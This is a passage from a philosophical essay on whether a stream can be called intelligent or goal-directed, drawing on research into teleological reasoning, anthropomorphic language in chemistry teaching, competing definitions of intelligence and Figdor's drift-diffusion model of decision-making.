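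So people readily infer trying from movement, and character from trying. This doesn't show that they would do the same for water. The researchers animated the shapes to look like characters, and the students may have called the triangle a bully without believing it, as people call a cartoon mouse clever. The students also didn't treat everything that moved as alive. They said that the shapes moved the door, never the reverse. A stream may be more like the door, since people can usually see what makes it move.

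In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen and colleagues (2013) asked physical scientists to judge explanations as true or false, either at speed or without a time limit. Some of the explanations gave a natural thing a purpose that science doesn't recognise, such as that the Earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. The scientists accepted more of these when they had to hurry. Kelemen and colleagues concluded that people explain things in terms of purpose by default, and that scientific training suppresses this habit but doesn't remove it.

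Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022) dispute this conclusion in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* In two large online studies, they found that the usual rules for excluding participants left different sorts of people in the hurried and unhurried groups. They also found that a general tendency for hurried people to accept more false explanations could account for the difference between the groups. If so, a hurried scientist who agrees that the ozone layer has a purpose may just be making more mistakes. Roberts and colleagues also found no support for the assumption that accepting such explanations is effortless while rejecting them takes work. It therefore seems unsafe to conclude from the speeded tests that scientists secretly believe in purposes.

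Evidence from chemistry lessons is closer to the question about water, because teachers and students often say that atoms "want" things. In *The secret life of the chemical bond*, Taber and Watts (1996) describe an interview with a student they call Jas, an advanced chemistry student who soon afterwards easily passed her end-of-year test. She agreed that a sodium atom wants to form compounds. The interviewer then asked whether it likes, desires and enjoys forming them, and whether it decides to do so after due reflection. She accepted each version, though she laughed at one.

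Later in the interview, Jas said that bonding "just happens" and that the atom doesn't think. A few minutes later, she said a sodium atom left without a chlorine partner was probably jealous. When the interviewer asked what feelings it had, she said it had none.

The interviewer supplied most of the emotional words, so Jas may have been going along with the questions rather than reporting a belief. She also gave a correct physical reason, that the atom would end up at a lower energy level. But if she knew that "wants" was only a manner of speaking, she still drew conclusions from it. Taber and Watts present such interviews as illustrations and don't estimate how many students respond this way.

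Anthropomorphism is "weak" when a student uses "wants" as a metaphor and "strong" when the student takes the wanting to explain the reaction. Strong anthropomorphism may prevent students from learning more. A student who thinks atoms react because they want a full outer shell of electrons has no reason to ask about electrical forces, and the idea of a full shell does little to explain hydrogen bonds or the weak attractions between molecules.

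Many students also prefer explanations by ends. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Students prefer teleological explanations* summarises a 2013 study by Talanquer. One question asked why oxygen atoms tend to form two bonds. Students could answer that this satisfies the octet rule, a rule of thumb that atoms end up with eight outer electrons, or that oxygen has two half-filled orbitals with room for electrons from other atoms. Among students in the second semester of general chemistry, 74 per cent preferred the octet rule. Students at other stages, including postgraduates, also strongly preferred explanations by ends. Neither answer mentions desires, so the students may have chosen the octet rule because it was familiar and easy to remember.

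Such language has benefits. The Royal Society of Chemistry also reports Talanquer's view that textbook talk of natural "tendencies" and "preferred" directions helps students predict what will happen in new situations. Taber and Watts cite the education researcher Jay Lemke, who estimated that formal scientific language engaged 20 to 25 per cent of a class, while personified language engaged 80 to 90 per cent. *Intentional water and tired wood* (2024), which is about primary teachers who talk this way about water, describes intuitive explanations as rules of thumb that save mental effort.

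None of these studies tests the broad notion directly. Researchers could do so by teaching one group the definition of trying₂ and another group the same facts about slopes and pressure, then asking both whether the stream minds being dammed and whether it will look for another way out if the dam holds. If the first group said yes more often, the word would still be conveying its old meaning despite the new definition. Jas's interview suggests this might happen, but it is weak evidence because it involved one student answering leading questions.

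### One scale for very different things

Defenders of the broad notion can accept these drawbacks if the benefits are large enough. The main benefit is that they can compare things that have little in common physically, such as a wolf, a slime mould and an oil droplet.

Human intelligence tests are no use for such comparisons because, as Coelho Mollo points out, they often include verbal and mathematical tasks. An octopus would fail these even if it could solve other problems, such as opening a jar.

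A broad definition also changes the question from whether something is intelligent to how intelligent it is. Carnap noticed that science often progresses this way. People first sorted things into warm and cold, then compared which was warmer, and finally measured temperature in degrees. A defender of the broad definition may hope that "intelligent" will develop similarly, with water near the bottom of the scale.

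The comparison with temperature also shows that, although we can ask how intelligent a system is, we don't yet have a scale on which to answer. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one give nearly the same reading for the same cup of tea, and no heat flows between two touching cups at the same temperature. The proposed measures of intelligence don't agree in this way even about a single stretch of water, and we can infer little from two systems having the same score.

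Coelho Mollo raises a further difficulty with calling nearly everything slightly intelligent. We would still want to distinguish a bacterium from a crow, so we would have to draw new distinctions within intelligence, and the liberal definition would then differ from a stricter one mainly in its terminology. Likewise, if two people agree that a stream lacks learning and generality, but one says it has the lowest grade of intelligence and the other says it has none, they differ only in how they use the word.

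A narrow definition has problems too, because it can settle by stipulation what researchers should find out by experiment. If intelligence requires neurons, a slime mould isn't intelligent no matter what it does in a maze, and neither is any machine built from silicon. If it requires language, a crow that bends a wire into a hook to reach food doesn't count. These definitions also exclude water, but for a poor reason, since its lack of neurons tells us little about how well it finds its way. A better reason is that water at a fork first takes the same branch even when someone swaps where the branches lead.

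But we can avoid human bias without including water. Coelho Mollo's definition could apply to a plant or a robot, but water doesn't meet it. To compare people with AI systems, Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. A stream makes no predictions, so it doesn't qualify. Neutrality between species, or between organisms and machines, is therefore not an advantage of the broad definition over every stricter one.

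In debates about AI, writers use water to argue about what "intelligence" means. The Institute For Figuring describes an essay that opens with the question "Is Water Intelligent?" and concludes that artificial general intelligence is a delusion based on narrow, computational ideas of what counts as smart. The broad definition supports a more limited conclusion. If a stream can be intelligent without having a mind, then calling a machine intelligent leaves open whether it has one. By the same reasoning, showing that a machine has no mind doesn't show that it is unintelligent.

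The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaviour alone can't make a machine intelligent. He imagined one that stores a sensible response to every possible input and looks up the right one. It would behave like a person, but Block thought it clearly had no intelligence. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine. For conversations of just 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would have to handle up to 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A working definition may still be useful for real machines even if it fails in a case that can't arise.

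### Could the old words already apply?

If Figdor is right that words like "decide" already apply literally beyond humans, we may not need a new definition, at least for living things. In *Pieces of Mind*, she bases her argument partly on mathematical models that scientists first used for people and now also use for other species.

In one such model, a decision-maker accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Suppose the two thresholds are one unit away from the starting point, on opposite sides, and v is the average rate at which evidence accumulates for the correct option. With noise of a standard size, the average time to decide is

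T = tanh(v) / v,

and the chance of choosing correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᵛ).

With strong evidence (v = 2), a decision takes 0.48 units of time on average and is correct 98 per cent of the time. With weak evidence (v = 0.5), it takes 0.92 units and is correct 73 per cent of the time. People are also slower and less accurate when two options are hard to tell apart, and so are fruit flies choosing between similar strengths of an odour. Figdor takes this kind of match as evidence that flies and people are doing the same thing, and that "decides" should therefore mean the same for both.

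But the same equations also describe a speck of dust in water. Suppose a weak current carries the speck towards one wall of a channel while water molecules knock it about at random. If the current is weaker, the speck takes longer to reach a wall and more often reaches the wall it was drifting away from. With suitable units, the formulas for T and P are the same. If sharing a model were enough to make a process a decision, the speck would be deciding which wall to touch. Similarly, the term for soil creep on a hillside has the same form as the equation for heat spreading through a metal bar, but this doesn't make soil creep a kind of heating.

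Figdor can reply that a model also includes an interpretation of its terms. In the fly, the quantity that accumulates is evidence about an odour, and reaching the threshold makes the fly turn. The speck's position isn't evidence about anything. This seems a good reply, but it defends the claim about flies by relying on a feature that water lacks. To use Figdor's argument, a defender of the broad notion would have to find something in a stream that serves as evidence, but a stream responds only to the forces acting on it.

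Her view also makes the argument about being wronged more serious for flies than for streams. If a fly wanted things in the same sense as a person, nobody could dismiss the argument by saying that "wants" had changed its meaning. Anyone who still thought a fly couldn't be wronged would have to explain why wanting something isn't enough. Perhaps being wronged also requires the ability to suffer.
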